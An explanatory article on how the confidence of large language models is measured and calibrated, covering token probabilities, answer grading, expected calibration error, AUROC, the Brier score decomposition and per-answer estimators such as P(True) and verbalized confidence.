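# Calibration of language model confidence and its relation to confidence scores for single answers

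## What it means for a language model to be confident

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions and writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Its wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones, so researchers try to give each answer a number for how likely it is to be correct. The model's confidence is *calibrated* when these numbers match how often the answers are right, so that, for example, about 80% of all answers given 80% confidence are correct.

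Calibration is a property of large groups of answers, but a person who asks a question wants to know how much to trust the one answer they received. A procedure that scores a single answer is a *per-answer confidence estimator*. Having a good estimator is different from having a calibrated model, although each depends on the other and people often treat them as the same thing.

### Token probabilities

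A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as simply a model that does this. To generate text, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The teaching slides *Transformers and Large Language Models* give the example of answering who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The first token is "Charles", and once it is added, "Darwin" becomes the most probable next token.

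A language model generates an answer one token at a time, and the answer's probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Suppose "Charles" has a probability of 0.6 and "Darwin" has a probability of 0.95 when it follows "Charles". The answer "Charles Darwin" then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57.

The 57% is the chance of getting exactly those two tokens if the software drew each one at random according to the model's probabilities, not the chance that the answer is right. Much of the other 43% may belong to other correct answers, such as "Darwin" alone or "The naturalist Charles Darwin". In *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023) note that confidence is hard to estimate for language models partly because many strings share one meaning and the number of possible strings grows exponentially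 with length.

Longer sentences also tend to get lower probabilities, because a sentence's probability is the product of its token probabilities. A correct sentence of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a probability of about 0.36. Researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which cancels the effect of length and gives 0.95. But this measures how predictable a typical token is, and a typical token can be very predictable in a false sentence too.

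The gap between token probability and confidence is easier to see in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Suppose a model makes a mistake in the second step of an arithmetic problem. The final number may follow almost inevitably from that mistake, and the model then gives its tokens a probability near 1. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence separately from the probability of the text for this reason, and its measurements support the distinction. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, got 35% of the problems right on the hardest of the paper's three sets of maths questions, while the average probability of its answer tokens was too high by about 62 percentage points.

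A model first learns its token probabilities in *pretraining*, when developers train it to predict the next token across a vast body of text. They then train it further in *post-training*, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), post-training may make token probabilities a worse guide to correctness.

### Somebody has to grade the answers

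Confidence in an answer means confidence that it is correct, so every study of confidence needs a way to judge whether answers are correct. This is fairly easy for maths, since a program can compare the final number with the known solution. It is hard for most other questions, and the choice of grader can change a study's results.

The crudest method is *exact match*, which counts an answer as right only if it equals an entry on a list of reference answers, after some tidying of the text. Other methods count shared words or compare numerical representations of the two texts' meanings, and then need a cut-off score above which an answer passes. Researchers increasingly use another language model to judge the answer, given the question and the reference. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that string comparison takes little computation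 but often rejects correct answers that are worded differently. A judging model can handle paraphrases, but it needs more computation and may introduce biases.

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people check answers that two models gave to questions from three public datasets. Of the 141 answers the annotators could call right or wrong, 115 were right. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones.

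The *base rate* is the share of all answers that are correct. In this sample of 141 answers, it is 82% by the human labels and 48% by exact match. A confidence of 80% on every answer would therefore be only 2 points too low by the human labels but 32 points too high by exact match, even though the model and its answers are the same in both cases.

The error also affects decisions. Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to choose among several ways of adjusting the models' stated confidence. The chosen versions did better than the unadjusted numbers under exact match but worse under the human labels. With the chosen versions, a system that returned only answers with confidence of at least 0.8 would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 and 8 more wrong ones. On a fresh set of questions, the difference under human labels shrank and may be zero, so the size of the harm is uncertain.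 The mechanism is clearer. Exact match's mistakes were all correct answers marked wrong, and each favoured whichever confidence score was lower for that answer.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that random grading errors make confidence methods harder to tell apart but don't favour any of them, whereas errors that share a cause with the confidence score bias the comparison. Its example is answer length. Some word-overlap graders mark long answers down, and some confidence methods give long answers low scores, so the two agree for a reason unrelated to whether the answers are true. Answer length alone, used as a confidence score, was competitive with real methods under word-overlap and meaning-similarity graders, but came last when models judged the answers.

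Santilli and colleagues recommend using models to judge answers, since these agreed best with human annotators on 450 sampled answers. The judge in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) follows written rules. It marks a response correct if it clearly gives the right answer or an unambiguous synonym and offers no conflicting answer, and it labels refusals separately. Its verdicts matched a human annotator's in 98% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of question.

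That is reassuring for questions of that sort, but it should not be generalized much further. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports cases in which judging models marked long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. A judge that sees only the reference list can also mark a correct answer wrong because the list omits it. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in their sample from EVOUNA, a public collection of graded answers, are factually correct. On 26 such answers from their development data, judges with only the references averaged about 0.3 out of 1, while judges with retrieved facts averaged 0.65 to 0.78.

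Graders also have to decide how to count refusals. On the fresh set of questions, Feng and colleagues found an inconclusive difference when they excluded the model's 32 refusals, and a statistically clear one when they counted them as failures. Any figure for a model's confidence therefore depends on the grader, and is hard to interpret if published without the grading rule.

### Too high and too low

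A *confidence score* is a number from 0 to 1 attached to an answer and intended as the probability that the answer is correct. A researcher can use the 0.57 for "Charles Darwin" as a confidence score, but it takes experiments to find out whether it is a good one. A model is *overconfident* if its scores are on average higher than the share of its answers that are correct, and *underconfident* if they are lower.

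*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives a reason not to read these words as descriptions of character. The study used five open models and four question sets, for twenty combinations. It held each answer and its grade fixed and measured the probability of the answer's tokens (as a geometric mean) in different contexts. When the answers were placed after the bare question, their average score was 0.149, below the actual accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. When the same answers were placed after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability, the average was 0.732, above the accuracy in all 20.

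The same model, with the same answers, is underconfident by one measurement and overconfident by the other. "The model's confidence" is therefore shorthand for the output of a particular measuring procedure. The main experiments used small models and short questions, but the dependence on context also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

The choice of grader can change how well calibrated a model's confidence scores appear. When Kim and Kang switched to exact-match grading, measured accuracy fell by about 11 points on average. Where confidence scores had been too low, this narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the scores looked better calibrated.

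### Calibration

The usual definition of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers a forecaster who announces a chance of rain each day. He is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days he gave a 30% chance, and likewise for his other percentages. A plot of the observed share of rainy days against his forecasts then lies on the diagonal.

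A language model's confidence scores are calibrated if P(correct | score = p) = p for every value p that the score can take. For example, 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 should be correct. It is not enough for the average score to equal the overall accuracy. Suppose a model gives half of its answers a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, and 70% of each half are correct. The average score and the accuracy are both 0.7, so the model is neither overconfident nor underconfident overall. It is still badly calibrated, because the 0.9 answers are correct too rarely and the 0.5 answers too often.

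Calibration is also distinct from accuracy. In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) staged live contests between people and models on questions whose clues grew gradually easier. The models were more accurate, but the people were generally better calibrated.

Dawid reports that experienced weather forecasters do well by this standard. He warns that someone who knew only how often it rains in Denver, and forecast that percentage every day, would also pass. These forecasts would match the record but would not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

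### One answer at a time

A per-answer confidence estimator takes a question and one answer and returns a confidence score for that answer. The main families are these:

- Token probabilities: combine the probabilities of the generated tokens into one number.
- The model's own statement: ask the model to write down how likely its answer is to be correct.
- Repeated sampling: put the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree in meaning.
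- Probes: train a small classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to predict whether the answer is correct.
- Separate judging models: have another model rate the answer, for example as incorrect, uncertain or correct, which *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) turns into 0, 0.5 and 1.

Even good calibration doesn't guarantee that a particular answer is right. Suppose someone asks a well-calibrated system whether two medicines are safe together and gets a "yes" with a score of 0.9. Nine in ten of the system's answers with that score are right, but this answer could be one of the wrong ones, and the system would still be well calibrated.

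A single case may not have a probability of its own for a confidence score to match. Dawid doubts that rain on a particular day has a "true" probability, because finding it would require identifying other days that are the same in all relevant respects, and he suspects that no two forecasters would agree on which days those are. *The calibration question* (1984), a paper in the philosophy of science, goes further and dismisses long-run frequency as irrelevant to the probability of any one event. On that view, calibration describes an assessor's opinions as a whole, not any single opinion.

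Someone who must act on a single answer has little to go on except how often similar answers were right, so a 90% record is more useful to her than no record. The difficulty is deciding which answers count as similar. Suppose she asks about two medicines and the answer scores 0.9. That answer belongs to the group of all answers that scored 0.9, the group of answers about medicines, and the smaller group of answers about those two medicines. The system may be right 90% of the time in the first group and far less often in the last. How useful a group's accuracy is for judging a single answer depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

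## How calibration differs from telling right answers from wrong ones

A confidence score can match the record perfectly and still give no hint about which answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, and three estimators score the same answers:

- Estimator A gives every answer 0.80.
- Estimator B gives 0.95 to 700 answers, of which 665 are correct, and 0.45 to the other 300, of which 135 are correct.
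- Estimator C sorts the answers into the same two groups as B, but gives them 0.99 and 0.92.

A and B are both perfectly calibrated. With A, 80% of the answers that score 0.80 are correct. With B, 95% of the answers that score 0.95 are correct, as are 45% of those that score 0.45. But a user who gets an answer from A learns only the model's average accuracy, much like someone listening to Dawid's forecaster in Denver, who announces the same chance of rain every day. With B, the user learns whether the answer comes from a group in which 5% of answers are wrong or one in which 55% are.

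C carries the same information as B, since anyone who knew how their scores correspond could convert one into the other. But C's scores are badly misleading if read as probabilities, because answers that score 0.92 are correct 45% of the time.

*Discrimination* is how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values. B has both calibration and discrimination, A has only calibration, and C has only discrimination. Each property has its own measures, and a good result for one property is easy to mistake for a good result for the other.

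### Measuring calibration

The condition for calibration, P(correct | score = c) = c, is easy to check for A, B and C because each uses only one or two scores. But many estimators produce scores like 0.8731, and two answers rarely get the same score. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that no finite sample is enough to compute this probability when the score can take any value between 0 and 1. Researchers therefore group answers with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the fraction of its answers that are correct.

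The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To compute it, a researcher takes a set of graded answers and does the following:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, for example ten bins of width 0.1, and put each answer in the bin that contains its score.
2. In each bin, compute the average score and the share of correct answers.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two.
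4. Average these differences over all bins, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

As a formula,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where the sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of correct answers in the bin and conf(b) is the average score.

A and B have an ECE of 0. C's scores are 0.04 too high for 700 answers and 0.47 too high for 300, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.47 = 0.169.

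A *reliability diagram* plots the same comparison, with each bin's accuracy against its average score. A calibrated estimator's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident one's lie below it. C has one point just below the diagonal, at a score of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.95, and another far below it, at 0.92 and 0.45. The diagram therefore shows which bins are miscalibrated, while the ECE combines all the bins into one average. But as Guo and colleagues note, the diagram doesn't show how many answers are in each bin. A point far from the diagonal could represent five answers or five thousand, so many researchers print a histogram of the scores underneath.

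Guo and colleagues also describe the *maximum calibration error*, the largest gap in any bin, for high-risk uses where the worst case matters more than the average. This measure depends on the choice of bins. For the same answers and scores, C's maximum error is 0.47 with fifteen bins of equal width but 0.169 with ten, because with ten bins both of its scores fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0.

### What the bins do to the result

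C's ECE is 0.169 with either ten or fifteen bins, because both of its scores are too high. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Suppose an estimator gives 100 answers a score of 0.91 and 99 of them are correct, and gives 100 others a score of 0.99 and only 91 are correct. With ten bins, all 200 answers share a bin with an average score of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.95, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups fall in separate bins and the ECE is 0.08. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) warn in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that an apparent improvement in calibration may come from this kind of cancellation.

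Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, averaging within bins never raises the measured calibration error, and they construct cases where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. They also tested a real image classifier on 25,000 images. With 15 bins, they measured a calibration error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice as high.

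Using many more bins leaves few answers in each, so a bin's accuracy can differ substantially from its average score by chance. Suppose ten answers have a score of 0.8 and each really has an 80% chance of being correct. Exactly eight will be correct only about 30% of the time, and the average gap between score and accuracy will be about 0.10. The ECE uses absolute differences, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out, and even a perfectly calibrated estimator will almost always have a positive ECE. With 1,000 answers in the bin instead of ten, the average gap falls to about 0.01.

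Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulation. They generated data from a perfectly calibrated model whose scores imitated those of an image classifier, drew samples of 200, and computed the calibration error with fifteen bins of equal width. Across a million repetitions, the measured error was systematically large, although the true error was zero. In other simulations, the measured error was too low, and the best number of bins grew with sample size. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) reaches the compatible theoretical result that the bias becomes negligible when the number of bins is small relative to the sample size.

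The bias can also change which method looks best. For each of ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues tested which of three correction methods scored best under different calibration measures. The standard binned error led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for three of the ten classifiers. A measure that puts equal numbers of examples in each bin, and uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises with confidence, did so for seven. They had to use an estimate because the true error of a real classifier is unknown. Nixon and colleagues also found that the ranking of correction methods depended heavily on the choice of calibration measure.

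Reliability diagrams also depend on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using nine, ten and eleven bins, and the three diagrams differed drastically. They propose an algorithm that merges neighbouring scores wherever the observed frequency would otherwise fall as the score rises. This removes the need to choose bins, but it assumes that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of being right.

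Another repair, from *V-ECE* (2026), estimates accuracy at each score on one set of data and measures the error on another, so that noise can no longer inflate the result. Smooth ECE replaces the bins with a smoothed curve. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) describes smooth ECE as more precise but says it keeps the main drawbacks of ordinary ECE. This seems right, because the biggest drawback has little to do with bins. Estimator A is useless for finding errors even though its measured ECE of 0 is perfectly accurate.

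*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) uses the term "bucket collapse" for the case where every prediction gets the base rate as its confidence. All the predictions then fall in one bin, and the ECE can be zero. This requires only an estimate of how often the model is right, with no knowledge of individual answers.

### Measuring discrimination

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of correct answers that score above a cut-off against the share of wrong answers that do, for every possible cut-off. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often someone would win a bet that the correct prediction in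 such a pair has the higher confidence. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

Estimator A gives every answer the same score, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5. For B, there are 800 correct and 200 wrong answers, which make 160,000 pairs:

- In 665 × 165 = 109,725 pairs, the correct answer scores 0.95 and the wrong one 0.45.
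- In 665 × 35 + 135 × 165 = 45,550 pairs, both answers have the same score.
- In 135 × 35 = 4,725 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher score.

Counting ties as half, B's AUROC is (109,725 + 22,775) / 160,000 = 0.828.

C's AUROC is also 0.828 because C ranks the answers in the same order. Dividing all of B's scores by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.828, even though the scores would then give the highest-ranked answers less than a 1% chance of being right.

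Researchers disagree about whether AUROC's insensitivity to scale is a strength. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC, arguing that a measure that depends on the exact confidence numbers would penalize signals that may rank answers well. It argues that models often state confidence on the wrong scale, and that agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) objects that AUROC is less interpretable and less useful for deployment, because it doesn't show whether the confidence numbers mean anything.

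Both positions are reasonable, for different uses. If a company wants to send the least certain tenth of a model's answers to a human reviewer, it only needs the ranking. A doctor who reads "0.92" next to an answer needs 92% of answers with that score to be correct. Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor ranking. Replacing 0.99 with 0.95 and 0.92 with 0.45 turns C into B, but no such replacement can turn A into B, because answers with equal scores would still have equal scores afterward.

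Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that neither calibration nor discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, guarantees the other. They criticize research on confidence in the meaning of answers, as opposed to their exact wording, for mostly measuring discrimination and neglecting calibration.

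Training can improve a model's calibration without making it better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with a reward that depended partly on how well its stated confidence matched the correctness of its answers. The ECE fell, which would have looked like steady progress to a researcher tracking only that measure, but the AUROC did not improve. The model had shifted its stated confidence among a few frequently used values until it matched its average accuracy.

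A high AUROC also needs careful interpretation, because an estimator can get one without considering the answers. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each, and compared estimators that ignored what the answers were. One gave every answer a score of 0.5 and had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50, as for estimator A. Another scored every answer with its question's true success rate and had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

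The second estimator scores very well on both measures, but its AUROC comes entirely from separating easy questions from hard ones. If a model gives two contradictory answers to the same question, the estimator assigns them the same score, even though at most one can be right.

Xia and colleagues tested ten methods on eleven language models and found that most of the methods did poorly at giving different scores to answers with different meanings. A confidence score for a single answer should depend on the answer as well as the question, but an AUROC pooled over many questions can't show whether it does.

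### The Brier score

In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a measure, now called the *Brier score*, that is sensitive to both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower Brier score is better. With a confidence score of 0.95, the squared difference is 0.0025 if the answer is correct and 0.9025 if it is wrong.

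For A, 80% of the answers have a squared error of 0.04 and 20% have a squared error of 0.64, so the Brier score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The same calculation gives 0.1075 for B and 0.175 for C.

The Brier score has a useful property that the ECE lacks. Suppose an answer has a probability q of being correct and the estimator gives it a score of c. The expected squared error is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

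The second term doesn't depend on c, and the first is smallest when c = q. Reporting the true probability therefore gives a better score, on average, than reporting any other number. Statisticians call a measure with this property a *strictly proper scoring rule*. The ECE is not one, as Xia and colleagues point out, because an estimator can get the best possible ECE by reporting the base rate for everything. The Brier score correctly ranks B above A, although the two have the same ECE.

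However, the Brier score also ranks A above C, which is harder to defend. A contains no information about individual answers, while C contains as much as B and only needs its scores relabeled. Someone who chose between A and C by Brier score alone would choose A, even though relabeling its scores couldn't make it distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Splitting the Brier score into its parts

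Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, showed in 1973 how to separate the two properties that the Brier score combines. His decomposition follows from the equation above.

Put all answers with the same score into one group. Suppose group k contains a share w_k of all answers and has a score of c_k and an accuracy of a_k. The average squared error in the group is then

(c_k − a_k)² + a_k(1 − a_k),

which is the earlier equation with the group's accuracy in place of the probability q. Averaging over the groups gives

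Brier = Σ w_k(c_k − a_k)² + Σ w_k a_k(1 − a_k).

The first sum is the *reliability error*, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. It is 0 for a calibrated estimator.

The second sum is the error that would remain if every group's score equalled its accuracy. It gets smaller as the groups' accuracies move apart, towards 0 and 1. If ā is the base rate, a little algebra gives

Σ w_k a_k(1 − a_k) = ā(1 − ā) − Σ w_k(a_k − ā)².

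The term ā(1 − ā) is the *uncertainty*. It depends only on how often the model is right, and it equals the Brier score of an estimator that always reports the base rate. The sum Σ w_k(a_k − ā)² is the *resolution*, which measures how far the groups' accuracies lie from the base rate. Putting the parts together,

Brier = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty.

The uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for all three estimators. A has only one group, with an accuracy equal to the base rate, so its resolution is 0. B and C have the same two groups, so both have a resolution of 0.7 × (0.95 − 0.80)² + 0.3 × (0.45 − 0.80)² = 0.0525. They differ only in reliability error, which is 0 for B and 0.7 × 0.04² + 0.3 × 0.47² = 0.0674 for C.

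| Estimator | ECE | AUROC | Reliability error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | 0 | 0.828 | 0 | 0.0525 | 0.16 | 0.1075 |
| C | 0.169 | 0.828 | 0.0674 | 0.0525 | 0.16 | 0.1749 |

C does worse than A because its reliability error is larger than its resolution. If C's lower score were 0.80 instead of 0.92, its reliability error would be about 0.038 and it would do better than A, even though it would sort the answers exactly as before.

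There is no general rule about which fault worsens the score more. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends Murphy's result to every strictly proper scoring rule and shows that a calibrated forecast with more information never scores worse than one with less. When forecasts are miscalibrated, a forecast with more information can score worse than one with less, as C does compared with A.

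Resolution and AUROC both measure how well an estimator sorts answers, but AUROC also depends on which group gets the higher score. If an estimator swapped B's two scores, giving 0.45 to the better group and 0.95 to the worse one, its resolution would still be 0.0525 because the groups would be the same. Its AUROC would fall to 0.172, and its Brier score would include a reliability error of 0.25.

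The decomposition is exact only if all answers in a group have the same score. With ten bins of equal width, both of C's scores fall in one bin, which hides the difference in accuracy between answers with the higher score and answers with the lower one. The calculation then gives a resolution of 0 and a reliability error of 0.0286, and the parts add up to 0.1886 instead of 0.1749.

Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this by computing three Brier scores: one for the original scores, one for the recalibrated scores, and one for the constant base rate. Miscalibration is the first minus the second, and discrimination is the third minus the second. For C these are 0.1749 − 0.1075 = 0.0674 and 0.16 − 0.1075 = 0.0525, the same as in the table. Miscalibration minus discrimination plus the base rate's Brier score always equals the original Brier score exactly.

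The estimator ranks answers by a feature that distinguishes likely errors from likely successes. Calibration attaches the right probability to each position in that ranking.

### Three confidence scores on the same questions

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found that stated confidence can come fairly close to Estimator A, even though that estimator may look too contrived for anyone to use.

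The study covered five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and six question sets, three on facts and three on multi-step mathematical reasoning. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set had 500 questions, with 100 kept for testing. The hypotheses and pass rules were registered before the main experiment.

The study compared three ways of scoring confidence. For *verbalized confidence*, the model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and the researchers assigned each label a fixed probability. For *sampling agreement*, the model answered the question ten times, and the score reflected how much its answers agreed. The third was a probe on the model's internal activations. Most probes in this field learn to predict whether an answer is correct, but this one learned to predict whether the model's sampled answers would disagree with each other.

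The results did not support the registered hypothesis that sampling agreement would be best calibrated and verbalized confidence worst. On the pooled test questions, the ECEs were 0.043 for sampling agreement, 0.037 for the probe and 0.036 for verbalized confidence, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This comparison was flawed because each method had usable scores for a different set of questions, so Ghosh and colleagues also compared the methods on the 842 test questions that had all three scores. The models answered 28% of these correctly.

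| Confidence score | ECE (15 bins) | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Verbalized confidence had the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score. Sampling agreement had nearly twice the ECE but also twice the resolution, and the gain in resolution was much larger than the loss in calibration. Always reporting the base rate would have given a Brier score of about 0.202. Verbalized confidence lowered this by about 15%, the probe by 25% and sampling agreement by 28%.

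Verbalized confidence did well on ECE because it stayed near the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set that contributed to the comparison, it never went above 0.50. The models were usually wrong, but these low scores came from the researchers' recalibration, done separately for each combination, rather than from caution in the models. When the researchers asked the models for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a label, 87% of the responses were 90 or higher. If a model gives nearly the same confidence whether it is right or wrong, recalibration can do little except move its scores towards the average accuracy. The ECE is then excellent, but the scores are still poor at finding errors.

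The wording of the request also mattered a great deal. The researchers tried three formats: the number, the labels, and a choice between answering and passing. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats as evidence that all three measured the same thing. The correlations were between −0.07 and 0.25. The result in the table therefore applies only to one way of asking, and another might do better or worse.

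The gap in ECE is probably smaller than it looks. On 842 answers, a perfectly calibrated score spread evenly over fifteen bins would have an ECE of roughly 0.04 by chance alone, while one that stayed in a single bin would have an ECE of about 0.01. A small sample therefore inflates ECE more when scores are spread out than when they cluster. The gap also depends on the number of bins. With ten instead of fifteen, the ECEs of verbalized confidence and the probe are almost equal, at 0.033 and 0.034.

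The resolution figures may also be somewhat too high. Some combinations of model and question set were much harder than others, and a score recalibrated within each combination can reflect that difference even if it barely separates right from wrong answers there. Ghosh and colleagues found a sign of this elsewhere in their data, where recalibration raised the correlation between verbalized confidence and the probe from 0.09 to 0.83, mostly because the combinations differed in difficulty.

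The study also covers a single family of fairly small models, and the matched comparison uses only ten of the 30 combinations. Its probe scores come from a follow-up run that the researchers designed after seeing their first results. The exact ratio between the methods may well not carry over to larger models. Still, the three sets of scores show the same pattern on real answers as the invented estimators, and anyone choosing among them by ECE would have picked the set that was worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. Sampling agreement separated them best but took about ten times as much computation.

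## How a single answer gets its confidence score

An estimator can separate right answers from wrong ones only if it uses information that differs between them. The families of estimator get this information from different sources and need different amounts of computation. Some of the information is unavailable when a company offers its model only through an API, an interface that often returns only text.

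### Scores that ignore the answer

A per-answer confidence estimator is a function c = f(x, y), where x is the question, y is the answer and c is the score. Some methods compute only f(x), so their score reflects how likely the model is to get the question right and stays the same whatever the model answers.

Standard measures hardly distinguish the two kinds, which is why the score that used only difficulty in the simulation by Xia and colleagues did so well on both ECE and AUROC. Its AUROC of 0.83 follows from the spread of difficulty alone. The success rates p were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Correct answers come more often from easy questions, so their success rates have density 2p, while those of wrong answers have density 2(1 − p). The chance that a wrong answer's rate lies below p is 2p − p², so the chance that a random correct answer outranks a random wrong one is

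∫₀¹ 2p(2p − p²) dp = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6.

This score has an AUROC of 0.5 among answers to the same question, because it is the same for all of them. It could still help decide which questions to send to a stronger model. But it can't help choose between two candidate answers, and it is misleading when the model gets an easy question wrong.

To test real methods, Xia and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, group them by meaning. Their *sensitivity* measure compares the average gap in score between answers from the largest and smallest groups with the average gap between answers within the largest group. A score that ignores the answer has a sensitivity of 0. Averaged over the eleven models, the ten methods had sensitivities from 0.00 to 0.21 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and from 0.00 to 0.25 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. These values are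 low, given that scores of 0 or 1 drawn at random had a sensitivity of 0.18 in the simulation.

The problem is probably smaller than the figures suggest. Two different wrong answers both deserve low scores, so even a perfect estimator would have a sensitivity well below 1 on questions that a model often gets wrong. Still, one of the ten methods had a sensitivity of 0.00 on both question sets, which is hard to excuse.

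### Token probabilities

The score that takes the least computation is the product or geometric mean of the generated tokens' probabilities. The model has already computed these probabilities, so the only requirement is an API that returns them.

How well a confidence score works depends heavily on which tokens it covers. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google with 2 billion parameters. Its output had a fixed format, with a short answer in one field and a longer version in the next. The geometric mean over the short answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.64 over the whole output.

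Formatting and the longer version made up four-fifths of the output's tokens, and their probabilities can outweigh those of the answer tokens. Suppose an output has 4 answer tokens and 16 others. If the answer tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.98, the geometric mean is 0.86. If the answer tokens each have a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.85, the geometric mean is also 0.86. The second answer looks much safer than the first, but the averages are the same because the model had more ways to word the rest of the second output.

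An answer in a fixed format is easy to isolate, but in ordinary prose someone has to decide where the answer begins and ends. Even with short answers, results vary by question set. Xia and colleagues found that token probabilities ranked answers well on PopQA, with an AUROC of 0.84, but were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.39. On SciQ they were better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.08, but ranked answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.68.

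### Asking the model about its own answer

Token probabilities penalize an answer that has many possible wordings. A method called *P(True)* avoids this by turning the answer into a yes-or-no question. The software puts the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt, asks the model whether the answer is true, and reads the probabilities of the next token:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False")).

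If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.63 and "False" 0.07, the score is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.07) = 0.9. This method takes one more pass through the model and again requires token probabilities. Without them, the software can ask the model several times and count how often it replies "True".

The weakness of P(True) is that the model checks its own answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from Meta, in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. On factual questions with a single correct answer, the model was right 48% of the time, but the average P(True) was 79% with either version. Showing the model several candidate answers before it judged one of them raised the average to 88%.

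Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase that the user asks the model to write next to its answer. It requires access only to the text and adds only a few tokens. On the same questions, Llama-3.1-70B gave an average confidence of 95%. Asking for several candidate answers with a probability for each lowered this to 82%, still far above 48%. The number also depends on how the user asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues found that their three formats barely agreed. Training can improve a model's stated confidence.

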